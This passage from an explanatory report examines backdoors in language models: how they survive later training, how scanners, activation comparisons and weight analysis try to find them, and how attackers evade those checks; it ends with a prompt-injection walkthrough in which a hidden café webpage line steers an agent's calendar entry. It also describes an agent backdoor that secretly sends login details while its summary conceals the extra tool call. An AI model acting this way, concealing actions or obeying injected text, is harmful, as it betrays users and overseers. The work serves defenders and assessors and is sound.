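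The rise with model size is more consistent, since it appears for both triggers at the main dose. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters, and it assumes that the poison would make up the same share of a much larger corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens, so 0.1 per cent of it would be 5.9 billion tokens.

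### Clean training that switches a backdoor off

Other experiments make later training look like a good defence. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor in four open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters during supervised fine-tuning. Their 24,500 training examples included 4,500 in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. They changed 90 of those refusals (2 per cent) to teach compliance when a trigger was present, and the attack success rate was above 90 per cent.

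Clean preference training, whether by direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning from human feedback, then brought the rate to nearly zero in every model. Anyone who tested only the finished models would have concluded that the backdoor was gone.

The team then also poisoned the preference data by swapping the "better" and "worse" labels wherever the trigger appeared. With direct preference optimisation, the smallest model reached a 100 per cent success rate when 0.5 per cent of the refusals and 1 per cent of the preference pairs were poisoned. Poisoning only the preference pairs, at 1.5 per cent, gave a success rate of 92.8 per cent, and poisoning only the refusals, at up to 4 per cent, gave zero. Sanderson and colleagues present the first two as different ways to divide a total poisoning rate of 1.5 per cent. But the percentages refer to different datasets, so adding them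 does not give a total number of poisoned examples. The poisoned preferences clearly contributed most to the attack's success.

Combining the two poisoned datasets mattered more in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Poisoning 5 per cent of the preference labels had almost no effect by itself, but it kept the attack working in models that already had the backdoor from fine-tuning, except the smallest. Someone who tested each dataset separately, by training a model with only that one poisoned, could have judged both harmless.

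Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Their two-stage experiments don't quite show this, because the poisoned second stage began with a model whose backdoor still worked. The new poison may have preserved the backdoor rather than reactivated it. A better test would finish the clean training before adding more poison. One of their three-stage experiments does roughly that, with clean direct preference optimisation in the second stage and poisoned reinforcement learning in the third, and the original backdoor stayed largely suppressed.

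### Partial survival

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a result between near-complete survival and near-complete removal. They planted a backdoor in finished open models and then trained them further as coding agents, as a company might after downloading a model from someone else. When the trigger appeared, the agent sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker.

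The attack success rate started at 100 per cent. After 3,000 updates of clean supervised fine-tuning, it fell to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion and 7 per cent in the 30-billion. After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, it was 7, 20 and 8 per cent respectively. The team tested 100 prompts per model, so a one-point change represents a single prompt.

Clean training can weaken a backdoor even if it never includes the trigger, because both behaviours depend on the same weights. Write *L* for the model's error on the planted behaviour, which is low when the trigger reliably produces it. Let *g*<sub>b</sub> be the direction of change in the weights that raises this error fastest, *g*<sub>c</sub> the direction that does the same for errors on the clean task, and η the size of the update. After one small clean update,

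$$L_{\text{after}} \approx L_{\text{before}} - \eta \, (g_b \cdot g_c)$$

If the two directions broadly agree, the product is positive and the clean update accidentally strengthens the backdoor, whereas the update weakens it if they oppose each other. Survival should therefore depend on the backdoor's initial strength and how well it fits the clean training. In the team's experiments, the rate after fine-tuning rose from 23 per cent to as much as 95 per cent as initial strength increased, which supports the first part of this prediction. However, the approximation covers only one small step, and the directions change during training.

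An attacker who supplies the model can exploit this by adjusting the backdoor before release, without access to the developer's training data. Zhan and colleagues used this method to raise a backdoor's success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent in the 7-billion-parameter model. The rate was 76 per cent after reinforcement learning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports a larger difference after further fine-tuning on different tasks. Persistence fell below 30 per cent for ordinary backdoors, and often to zero in larger models, but stayed at 99 to 100 per cent for one designed to last.

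Planting the backdoor made at least one of the models that Zhan and colleagues used noticeably worse at coding. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 coding tasks before they planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards. A buyer who knew the original score would have noticed that something was wrong, though not necessarily what it was.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

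A defender cannot directly train a model to ignore a trigger that nobody has identified. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) instead planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, trained the model to behave normally when that trigger appeared, and checked whether the original backdoor had gone too. They ran 115 experiments on one 8-billion-parameter model, using planted behaviours such as deleting files and transferring money in a test environment.

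Planting the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56 per cent of cases. In the rest, the original weakened, survived intact or changed so that its trigger now produced the new behaviour. Unlearning the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. The original attack's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 runs when the researchers trained the model simply to continue with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when they trained it to point out the known trigger and refuse the malicious action.

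Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. Planting another in a model that already had two to four erased only about 36 per cent of them. But directly unlearning one of the originals, which a defender could do if they knew its trigger, still removed 52 of 60 others.

These backdoors were probably easier to remove than a careful attacker's would be. The researchers made no effort to help them survive, and had trained each model to announce in its reasoning that it had spotted the trigger, so that they could measure recognition separately from the harmful act. The method also requires the defender to put a new backdoor into the model, and the second step doesn't always remove it completely. In 3 of 40 runs, the new backdoor still worked 1 or 2 per cent of the time.

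A model can also stop acting on a trigger while retaining traces of it. Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model's activations with a tool that translates them into the words they make more likely. The model behaved normally, but words connected with the old trigger still appeared in its intermediate layers. The team did not test whether a little more poisoning would bring the behaviour back.

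### Why the results conflict

The stage at which an attacker plants a backdoor cannot fully explain whether it survives later training. Hubinger's backdoors survived after being planted during fine-tuning, but the harmful-request attack that Zhang and colleagues planted during pretraining failed.

A better explanation is that a planted behaviour survives when the later training does not cover it. Hu and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues took their preference data from the same public collection, in which people compare safer and less safe answers. Direct preference optimisation on this data left the command backdoor at about 91 per cent over 32 tries but reduced the harmful-request backdoor to nearly zero. The data trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the opposite of what the harmful-request backdoor does, but it does not cover which command to run when an innocent request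 mentions a certain folder. The failed attack by Zhang and colleagues also fits this explanation, since it concerned harmful requests and was followed by training on the same collection, although those models may never have learned the behaviour properly.

The amount of poison also differed. Sanderson and colleagues used at most a few hundred examples in fine-tuning, while the command backdoor came from 100 million tokens of varied prose. A backdoor trained in with half a million documents may be stronger at the outset, which is one of Zhan and colleagues' two conditions for survival. Nobody has yet planted the same behaviour at both stages with the same amount of poison and then trained both models identically, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes.

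Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. If a backdoor has a single-try rate of 1.8 per cent, a test of 100 different prompts, each tried once, would produce no failures about one time in six, and the backdoor would seem to have been removed. The same backdoor scores 10.5 per cent over 32 tries, so a test that allowed that many would suggest it had survived.

### What to ask a developer

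Later safety training is weak assurance that a planted behaviour is gone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports from its own comparative tests that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another. An assessor needs to know what the later training contained and what it could remove.

Some commercial systems are built on another company's weights. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from Cursor that started from the open model Kimi K2.5. The developer of such a system controls the later stages of training but inherits the effects of the earlier ones, and a malicious supplier could have designed a backdoor to survive further training.

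The assessor should ask who supplied the examples, preference labels and reward checks for each later stage, and whether any contractor supplied more than one of these. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, preference training removed the backdoor only when the preference data was clean. The order of the stages also matters, because if untrusted data came last, no later training could have weakened its effects.

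The developer of an agent should be able to show that post-training included the tools, files and kinds of request that the agent will handle in use. Training on thousands of polite refusals may have no effect on a planted command. The developer should also have kept a copy of the model from each training stage and run the same tests on every copy, because a backdoor can become easier to detect after fine-tuning. Any report of an attack success rate should include the number of different prompts and the number of tries per prompt.

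The most informative evidence would come from an experiment on the developer's own training process. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies plant harmless backdoors in large pretraining runs, at several doses, and check at the end which ones remain. This would measure survival at a scale that outside researchers can't afford. However, the planted behaviour would have to resemble the feared one. If post-training removes a harmless switch from English to German, that is little evidence that it would also remove a backdoor that runs commands. Without evidence from such an experiment, an assessor can still examine the finished model with scanners and try methods of targeted removal.

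## Inspecting a finished model for hidden behaviour

A tamperer could have changed any of the files in a downloaded model, including those that hold weights and those that hold code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats tampering with weights and tampering with code as separate problems. Malicious code can run as soon as somebody loads the model, before anyone types a prompt. This is ordinary malware, and malware scanners are the first defence against it. They don't help with a backdoor in the weights, because weights are numbers and no single number is harmful by itself.

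Several parties may also have handled the weights. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists adapters, merged models and quantised copies, whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, as ways for someone other than the original developer to compromise a model. Agents add plugins, tool descriptions and stored memories, any of which can carry a hidden instruction even if the weights are clean. An assessor therefore has to test the exact combination of files that will run, because testing the base model alone would miss a fault in an adapter.

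The harm a backdoor can do depends on what the model can access. Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated machine can't send anything out, whatever its weights encode. An agent with access to files and the internet can, and *SilentCall* (2026) describes one that does. The researchers fine-tuned an openly released model on matched pairs of clean and poisoned conversations. The agent works correctly until the computer's date reaches a chosen year. From then on, it adds a second tool call (a request to run a program or use a service) to the legitimate one, and the second call sends the user's login details to the attacker. The agent's written summary mentions only the legitimate work.

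People often check every tool call at first, but once the agent has been right many times, they switch to automatic approval and read only the summary. An assessor can instead read the log of tool calls and run some tests with the clock set forward. That would catch this backdoor, but an attacker could choose many conditions other than the date.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues from the same year in which fine-tuning the model, rather than anything in the input, triggers the backdoor. A company could scan such a model on delivery, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor itself by training the model on its own documents. The company therefore needs to scan the version it will actually run, after all fine-tuning.

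### How a network carries a trigger

Knowing what a trigger does inside a network makes it easier to find there. The network's activations are hard to read directly because each number helps represent many things at once. Researchers therefore often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can name.

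For *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computing institute, trained sparse autoencoders on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Fixed trigger sequences made these models continue English prompts in French or German. The team compared triggered prompts with translation requests and ordinary text to separate features that respond to the trigger from those that respond to a change of language.

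Some features identified the triggered prompts almost perfectly, but a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour. The behaviour was partly controlled by features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of the network reads and adds to. When the team switched off certain features there, the model stopped changing language. Switching on selected features made the model produce French or German without the trigger. The team concludes that different features detect the trigger, pass the signal through the layers and keep track of the output language.

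This arrangement makes a backdoor hard to find. Any multilingual model needs features for German, so a search for whatever produces the behaviour will lead to features that clean models also have. Investigators may find the trigger detector, but removing it may not change the behaviour.

Khilar (2026) ran into the same problem in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. Khilar could identify triggers from changes in a model's early layers, but the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time after all of those weights were restored to their original values. In a 32-layer model, the backdoor depended on the first eight layers taken together, but not on any particular four neighbouring layers.

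Looking for unusual activations can also fail. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was added, a harmful request produced activations much like those of a harmless one. That is presumably why the attack works, and a detector trained to flag unusual activations would not catch it.

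### Behavioural tests

An assessor who can only send prompts has the fewest options. Ordinary test prompts rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so some behavioural methods look for the backdoor's side effects instead.

ICLScan, which Pang and colleagues published in 2025, puts a dummy backdoor into the prompt by giving examples of a made-up trigger followed by the behaviour the tester is worried about. A poisoned model is supposed to pick up the dummy more readily than a clean one. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tested ICLScan at Microsoft on 36 models they had poisoned. It caught 13, and only when its prompts contained the exact output the team had planted, which a real assessor wouldn't have.

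*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) proposes monitoring the model's answers instead. One part of the system represents each answer's meaning as numbers and measures its distance from known safe answers. The other inserts questions with known answers and checks whether the replies stay consistent. The paper claims 92.5 per cent accuracy with no false positives. Accuracy counts both correct alarms and correct all-clears, so the share of triggered cases the system caught depends on the mix of test cases. If half the cases were triggered, the system would have missed 15 per cent of the triggered ones.

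More fundamentally, any monitor of this sort can raise an alarm only after the trigger has appeared. It may help protect a running model, but it can't show beforehand that the model has no hidden behaviour.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An assessor who has the model's files can run the model as often as necessary and record its activations, but cannot try every possible trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> five-token phrases. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition that Khilar cites, methods that searched for triggers mathematically recovered about 16 per cent of them. The organisers found this comparable to the result of sampling sentences at random.

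Bullwinkel and colleagues make the search much smaller by getting the model to leak its own training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and the team found that poisoned models reproduced their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

1. The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue. This is repeated with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
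2. A program groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short pieces, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates a score from how the model responds.
4. It takes the ten best pieces and measures whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate piece *x*, averaged over a set *P* of ordinary prompts *p*,

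$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

The Greek letters set how much each term counts, and a low total marks a likely trigger. The first term concerns attention, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. The poisoned models drew on the trigger's earlier tokens when processing its later ones, but drew on the trigger very little when processing the rest of the prompt. The second term measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, since a trigger that forces one fixed output leaves almost no spread. The third measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt, since the real trigger makes that answer very improbable.

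The main test used 41 models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team had poisoned 39 and downloaded the other two. All 41 repeat the same hostile phrase when the same short string appears in the prompt. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 (87.8 per cent) and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the five misses, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner sometimes reconstructed part of the planted output instead of the trigger.

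*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, describes an earlier scanner that reconstructs the planted output rather than the trigger. On three of the four model families in the comparison, it found between 43 and 92 per cent of the poisoned models, while the new scanner found between 67 and 100 per cent. On the fourth, the BAIT scanner did not finish within 24 hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that both BAIT and ICLScan did worse on their models than in the original papers. Their own scanner could also do worse when other people test it.

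Models may leak less about a backdoor when its trigger is rarer in the training data. Half of the training examples behind the 36-out-of-41 result contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for the same leakage in their own backdoored model, where the trigger appeared in about 5 per cent of examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The poisoned share can be far smaller in pretraining. Bullwinkel's team tested only backdoors planted by fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a model poisoned in pretraining would leak enough for the first step to work.

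The scanner also benefits from imprecise backdoors, which respond to more than their exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, so reconstructing part of the trigger was enough to detect the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. But Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor become more precise during later training on clean data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could deliberately train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

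In a second test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a certain year. The scanner detected five of the six, where a detection meant finding a candidate trigger that at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In one of the five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but had the same effect.

Bullwinkel's team emphasises that the method requires no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but this is doubtful for the fourth step, which checks whether a candidate has changed the answers. The team measured how similar the answers were to one another in the main test, and ran a security analyser on them in the code test. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model has to guess which measure to use, and neither would detect an extra tool call.

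A backdoor may also have no trigger string for a scanner to find. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style, and others that need several triggers at once. Microsoft's scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and the company recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that 1 per cent of the models on some download site are poisoned. (The figure is invented, since nobody knows the real one.) Let *h* be the scanner's hit rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, meaning the share of clean models it flags. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a flagged model really is poisoned:

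$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.01\,h}{0.01\,h + 0.99\,f}$$

The hit rate in the main test was 36 out of 41, so *h* is about 0.878. If *f* is zero, the probability that an alarm is right is 1.

But 13 clean models are too few to establish that *f* is zero. If the true rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent tests would be

$$(1 - f)^{13}$$

This probability is still 5 per cent when *f* is 20.6 per cent, so a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five could have produced the published result by chance. The table shows how different values of *f* would affect a scan of 10,000 models, 100 of them poisoned.

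| False-alarm rate | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88 | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 88 | 99 | 47% |
| 5% | 88 | 495 | 15% |
| 20.6% | 88 | 2,039 | 4% |

The published evidence is consistent with every row. Clean models greatly outnumber poisoned ones, so even a low false-alarm rate means many clean models are flagged. By the same reasoning, the team would need to test 299 clean models without a single alarm to bring the upper limit on that rate down to 1 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, more than half the flagged models would be clean.

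An alarm from this scanner at least comes with a candidate trigger that someone can test. The result is easy to judge if the trigger makes the model answer every question with the same insult, but harder if it makes the model write insecure code, because clean models do that too.

A clean result at first looks more useful than an alarm. About 12 of the 100 poisoned models would pass the scan, along with all 9,900 clean ones if there were no false alarms. A clean result would therefore lower the chance that a model is poisoned from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 800. With a false-alarm rate of 20.6 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 650, so uncertainty about that rate, which undermines the value of an alarm, has little effect on a clean result.

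The hit rate matters much more here, and 87.8 per cent applies only to one trigger and one planted phrase. If half of the poisoned models had backdoors that the scanner cannot detect, about 56 of the 100 would pass, and the chance that a model with a clean result is poisoned would be roughly 1 in 180. If all of them did, the chance would still be 1 in 100, and the assessor would have learned nothing from the scan. An attacker who has read the paper would try to plant a backdoor that the scanner cannot detect.

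### Comparing activations with a clean model

An assessor who also has a trustworthy model can look for differences between it and the suspect model, but any two models differ in thousands of harmless ways. Haselhorst and colleagues use training to remove these harmless differences. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect model's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything about the suspect model except its backdoor.

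They then run both models on a new set of prompts. For each prompt *x*, they add up the distance between the two sets of activations over the layers *l*:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert$$

A large value means the suspect model is doing something its imitator never learned to do. The defender reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for what they have in common.

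The team used the same new set of 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. They scored how near the top the relevant groups ranked, with 1 being a perfect order. Scores for eight backdoored models ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, while shuffling the groups at random gave 0.17 to 0.31. One model responded to gushing praise of Harry Potter by quoting the villain. Prompts that triggered this response scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, measured by the angle between the two models' activations. Prompts that nearly triggered it, which an assessor is more likely to have, scored only 3.7 standard deviations above.

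Even a clean model's ranking has a top ten, so this method gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate to put into Bayes' rule. Somebody has to read the prompts and decide whether they point to a backdoor. The results also depend on having prompts fairly close to the trigger. An AI system wrote most of the 518 groups of prompts without knowing about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few of the nearby groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. That assumption seems fair for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for a random string of characters. The rebuilt sleeper agent, which responds to such a string, had the lowest ranking score of the eight.

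The researchers also tried to defeat their own method by training a backdoored model to keep its activations close to the public model's. They report that this training could not hide the backdoor without also weakening it.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between a 360-million-parameter model and a copy fine-tuned to write insecure database code when the prompt stated a certain year. The best feature was active for 25 per cent of the triggered samples and none of the others. This was the highest rate the test allowed, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5 per cent of 2,500 samples, which is 125, and 500 of the samples contained the trigger.

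However, Kumar chose the best feature by checking each one against the list of triggered samples, which no assessor would have. The experiment shows that the backdoor leaves a clear mark on the activations of one small model, but it doesn't show that anyone could find that mark without knowing the trigger.

An assessor could avoid that problem if all backdoors changed models in the same way. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found some evidence that they partly do. The team compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B, an open model, on the same triggered prompts. Five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. The team then trained a classifier on the features of a single backdoor, which made models obey harmful requests. They applied it unchanged to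 other backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

The classifier's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5. The classifier did better than that, but it is far too weak for scanning everyday traffic, where nearly all prompts are clean. It also tests prompts rather than models, so it can work only if the trigger is among the prompts tested.

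Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* reported AUROC above 0.99 in 2024 with a simpler classifier. Anthropic trained it on activations from generic pairs of statements in which an assistant admits or denies doing something dangerous, which did not require knowing the trigger. When Mahmoud and colleagues built classifiers the same way for comparison, the scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. The near-perfect result may depend on how the original sleeper agents were made. The sources of the open sparse autoencoders also matter, because someone could have tampered with the file an assessor downloads.

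### Reading the weights

Unlike every method so far, Khilar's does not involve running a model that may be dangerous. It requires the suspect model's weights, the original model it was fine-tuned from, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of that original.

Khilar first subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. If fine-tuning trained the model to detect a certain token, the changes to the early layers should affect that token unusually strongly. So Khilar calculates how strongly the changes affect each token in the vocabulary and ranks the tokens by that strength.

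By itself, this ranking is nearly useless. Two unrelated clean fine-tuned versions of one model produced rankings with a correlation of 0.78, so most of the pattern comes from the original model. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in the clean versions. If *s*(*t*) is the score of token *t* in the suspect, and μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the mean and standard deviation of its scores in the clean versions, then

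$$z(t) = \frac{s(t) - \mu(t)}{\sigma(t)}$$

Among tokens that are not punctuation or short fragments, the one with the highest value is the best guess at part of the trigger. An assessor can then try likely phrases that contain it.

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before building the test backdoors. The tests used two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method flagged two of six clean models without an adjustment for how strongly fine-tuning had changed each model, and none with it. Six is an even smaller sample than Microsoft's 13, and no false alarms in six is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 39 per cent.

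The most useful part of the paper is Khilar's attempt to beat the method. When the attacker avoided changing the early layers, the method still found 12 of 14 triggers, and it found 10 of 12 when the attacker then retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage. Two other attacks beat the method completely. One kept the backdoor training out of more layers than the method reads and filled those layers with meaningless changes, which reduced recovery to 0 of 16. The other used the detection score during training to penalise the model for giving the trigger away. After this second attack, the backdoor still worked every time and the model's accuracy on clean prompts stayed the same.

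Khilar makes no claims for models much above a billion parameters, and related work suggests that larger models are harder to inspect. Some detectors classify adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights alone. One had to be calibrated on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. In another study, this approach separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but had an AUROC of only 0.65 on one with 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on detecting backdoors, concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models.

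### What no inspection can find

Some backdoors are beyond any practical inspection. Cryptography lets a website check a password while storing only a scrambled version of it, which is easy to compare with but practically impossible to reverse. If a network contained a check of that kind, an assessor could have every weight and still be unable to work out which input passes it.

Khilar summarises several proofs that backdoors can be undetectable in a finished model. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to plant a backdoor in certain two-layer networks so that no efficient method can detect it from the weights, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Choudhary and colleagues extended a similar result to pretrained image models. Bogdanov and colleagues showed that, for one class of deeper networks, even an assessor with unlimited computing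 power could not tell a backdoored network from a clean one.

All three proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data is in a weaker position, because the network has to learn the check from examples. Kaneko argues that poisoning can't install a check that is too hard to learn, and that an inspector with the weights can reconstruct any check the network can learn. If this is right, the proofs are more worrying for a model from a dishonest supplier than for one that an honest developer trained on poisoned web pages. However, Kaneko argues only that reconstruction is possible in principle, and Khilar's own method failed against an attacker who needed only to adjust the training.

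Another of the theoretical results Khilar cites concerns a defender who sees a model and an input and has to judge whether the input sets off a backdoor. The highest confidence the defender can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(F)\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

Here VC(*F*) measures how flexible the family of possible models is, ε is the largest share of inputs on which the tampered model may differ from the original, and Θ means that the expression holds up to a constant factor. In a rigid family of models, changing the output on one input forces changes on many others, so an attacker cannot hide a rare backdoor. A large neural network is extremely flexible, so unless ε is tiny, the second expression falls below one half and the defender can do no better than guess at random.

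### Removing a backdoor from a finished model

A backdoor is much easier to remove if a scan recovers its trigger, because a defender can then make the model unlearn the backdoor directly, as Huang and colleagues did. But a scanner may return a different string that works like the trigger, and it is uncertain whether unlearning that string would also disable the real trigger.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger can still try to disable the part of the network responsible for the backdoor, either by deleting selected neurons, known as pruning, or by suppressing features. Mahmoud and colleagues tried suppressing each of their five shared features while the model was running. Suppressing one reduced the attack success rate by 96 per cent for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the mood of a text, but by only 44 per cent for one that made it refuse ordinary requests. Suppressing another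 eliminated the refusals but had no effect on the mood backdoor. A defender who didn't know which backdoor was present therefore wouldn't know which feature to suppress. The team regards this as a way to study backdoors, not as a finished defence.

The same team had more success with prevention. They blocked the shared features during fine-tuning on poisoned data, and the attack success rate for harmful requests in Qwen3-8B was 3 per cent instead of 95. In one smaller model, however, the success rate of a backdoor that gave harmful advice to users in a certain country only dropped from 32 to 29 per cent. This approach is useful to a company that fine-tunes a model on data it doesn't fully trust, but not to a buyer whose model already has the backdoor.

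Latent adversarial training is a way to treat a finished model without knowing the trigger. The trainer looks for small changes to the model's activations, rather than to its prompts, that make it misbehave, and then trains it to behave properly despite them. In the targeted form, the trainer specifies the bad behaviour to look for, such as complying with harmful requests.

The reasoning is that a change to the activations can stand in for a trigger that nobody has found. Mahmoud and colleagues provide some support for this. Amplifying one feature produced the mood backdoor's behaviour on 89 per cent of prompts that had no trigger. But the trainer still has to guess what the hidden behaviour is. As with ordinary safety training, teaching a model to resist harmful requests probably wouldn't stop an agent from stealing passwords.

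Checking that the hidden behaviour has been removed is as hard as the original inspection, and the model may now fail in ways that are harder to notice. If a clean copy of the base model exists, it is often simpler to discard the suspect version and repeat the fine-tuning with trusted data. A company that bought somebody else's adapter can do this, but it won't work for a company whose only copy of the base model came from the supplier it distrusts.

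## Manipulating a model through what it reads in use

An attacker who controls something a model reads can manipulate the model even if nobody has tampered with its weights. The attacker doesn't need access to the training data or the model's files, so inspecting them wouldn't reveal the attack.

### Small changes that add up

Adversarial examples, such as altered stop signs that vision systems misread, are the oldest attack of this kind. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) explains them using a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

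Write *x<sub>i</sub>* for the inputs (for example, the brightness of each pixel), *w<sub>i</sub>* for the weights and *η<sub>i</sub>* for the attacker's changes. The model's output after the changes is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (x_i + \eta_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \eta_i$$

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The best plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε, so that all the changes push the output the same way:

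$$\text{largest shift} = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i|$$

With 1,000 inputs, weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and ε = 0.01, the shift is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the model answers "stop sign" for any score above zero, a picture that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each pixel has changed by at most 1 per cent of the range, or two or three of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the output by only about 0.03. The attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, the shift would be 10.

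For a deep network, which is not a simple sum, an attacker can calculate how the output responds to a tiny change in each input and use those responses in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because deep networks behave almost linearly over short distances. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes that. It traces exactly how a network's output changes along a straight line between two inputs, and it found that the slope changed more often on lines towards adversarial examples than on lines in random directions. The sum therefore explains why a linear model is vulnerable, but at best it only partly explains why deep networks are.

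As of 2025, no known defence made image classifiers immune to images altered to fool them. In a reference work from that year, Vassilev and colleagues count adversarial training among the few approaches that have remained effective. For image classifiers, this means training the model on altered images with the correct labels. It takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary images.

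### Instructions and data in one stream

With prompt injection, an attacker can write down what the model should do, because instructions and data share one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack on websites.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a query, the visitor can type a command and the database will run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the query and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token from the tokens before it. Developers can put tags around a web page and train the model to disregard instructions inside them.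 This helps, but the tags are part of the same stream of text, and training gives the model only a tendency to disregard those instructions.

Suppose a café owner adds a line to the café's website, in letters one pixel high, asking AI assistants to choose this café.

1. A user asks her agent to find somewhere near the station for lunch on Thursday and put it in her calendar.
2. The agent fetches the websites of four cafés. A separate program removes the layout and keeps all the text, including the tiny line.
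3. The application adds this text to the model's context, after the developer's instructions and the user's request.
4. The model calculates its next words from everything in the context. Training has made it likely to act on requests, and the hidden line reads like a request, so the model writes a tool call that puts this café in the calendar.
5. The application checks that the tool call has the right format and that the agent has permission to edit the calendar. Both are true, so it makes the entry.
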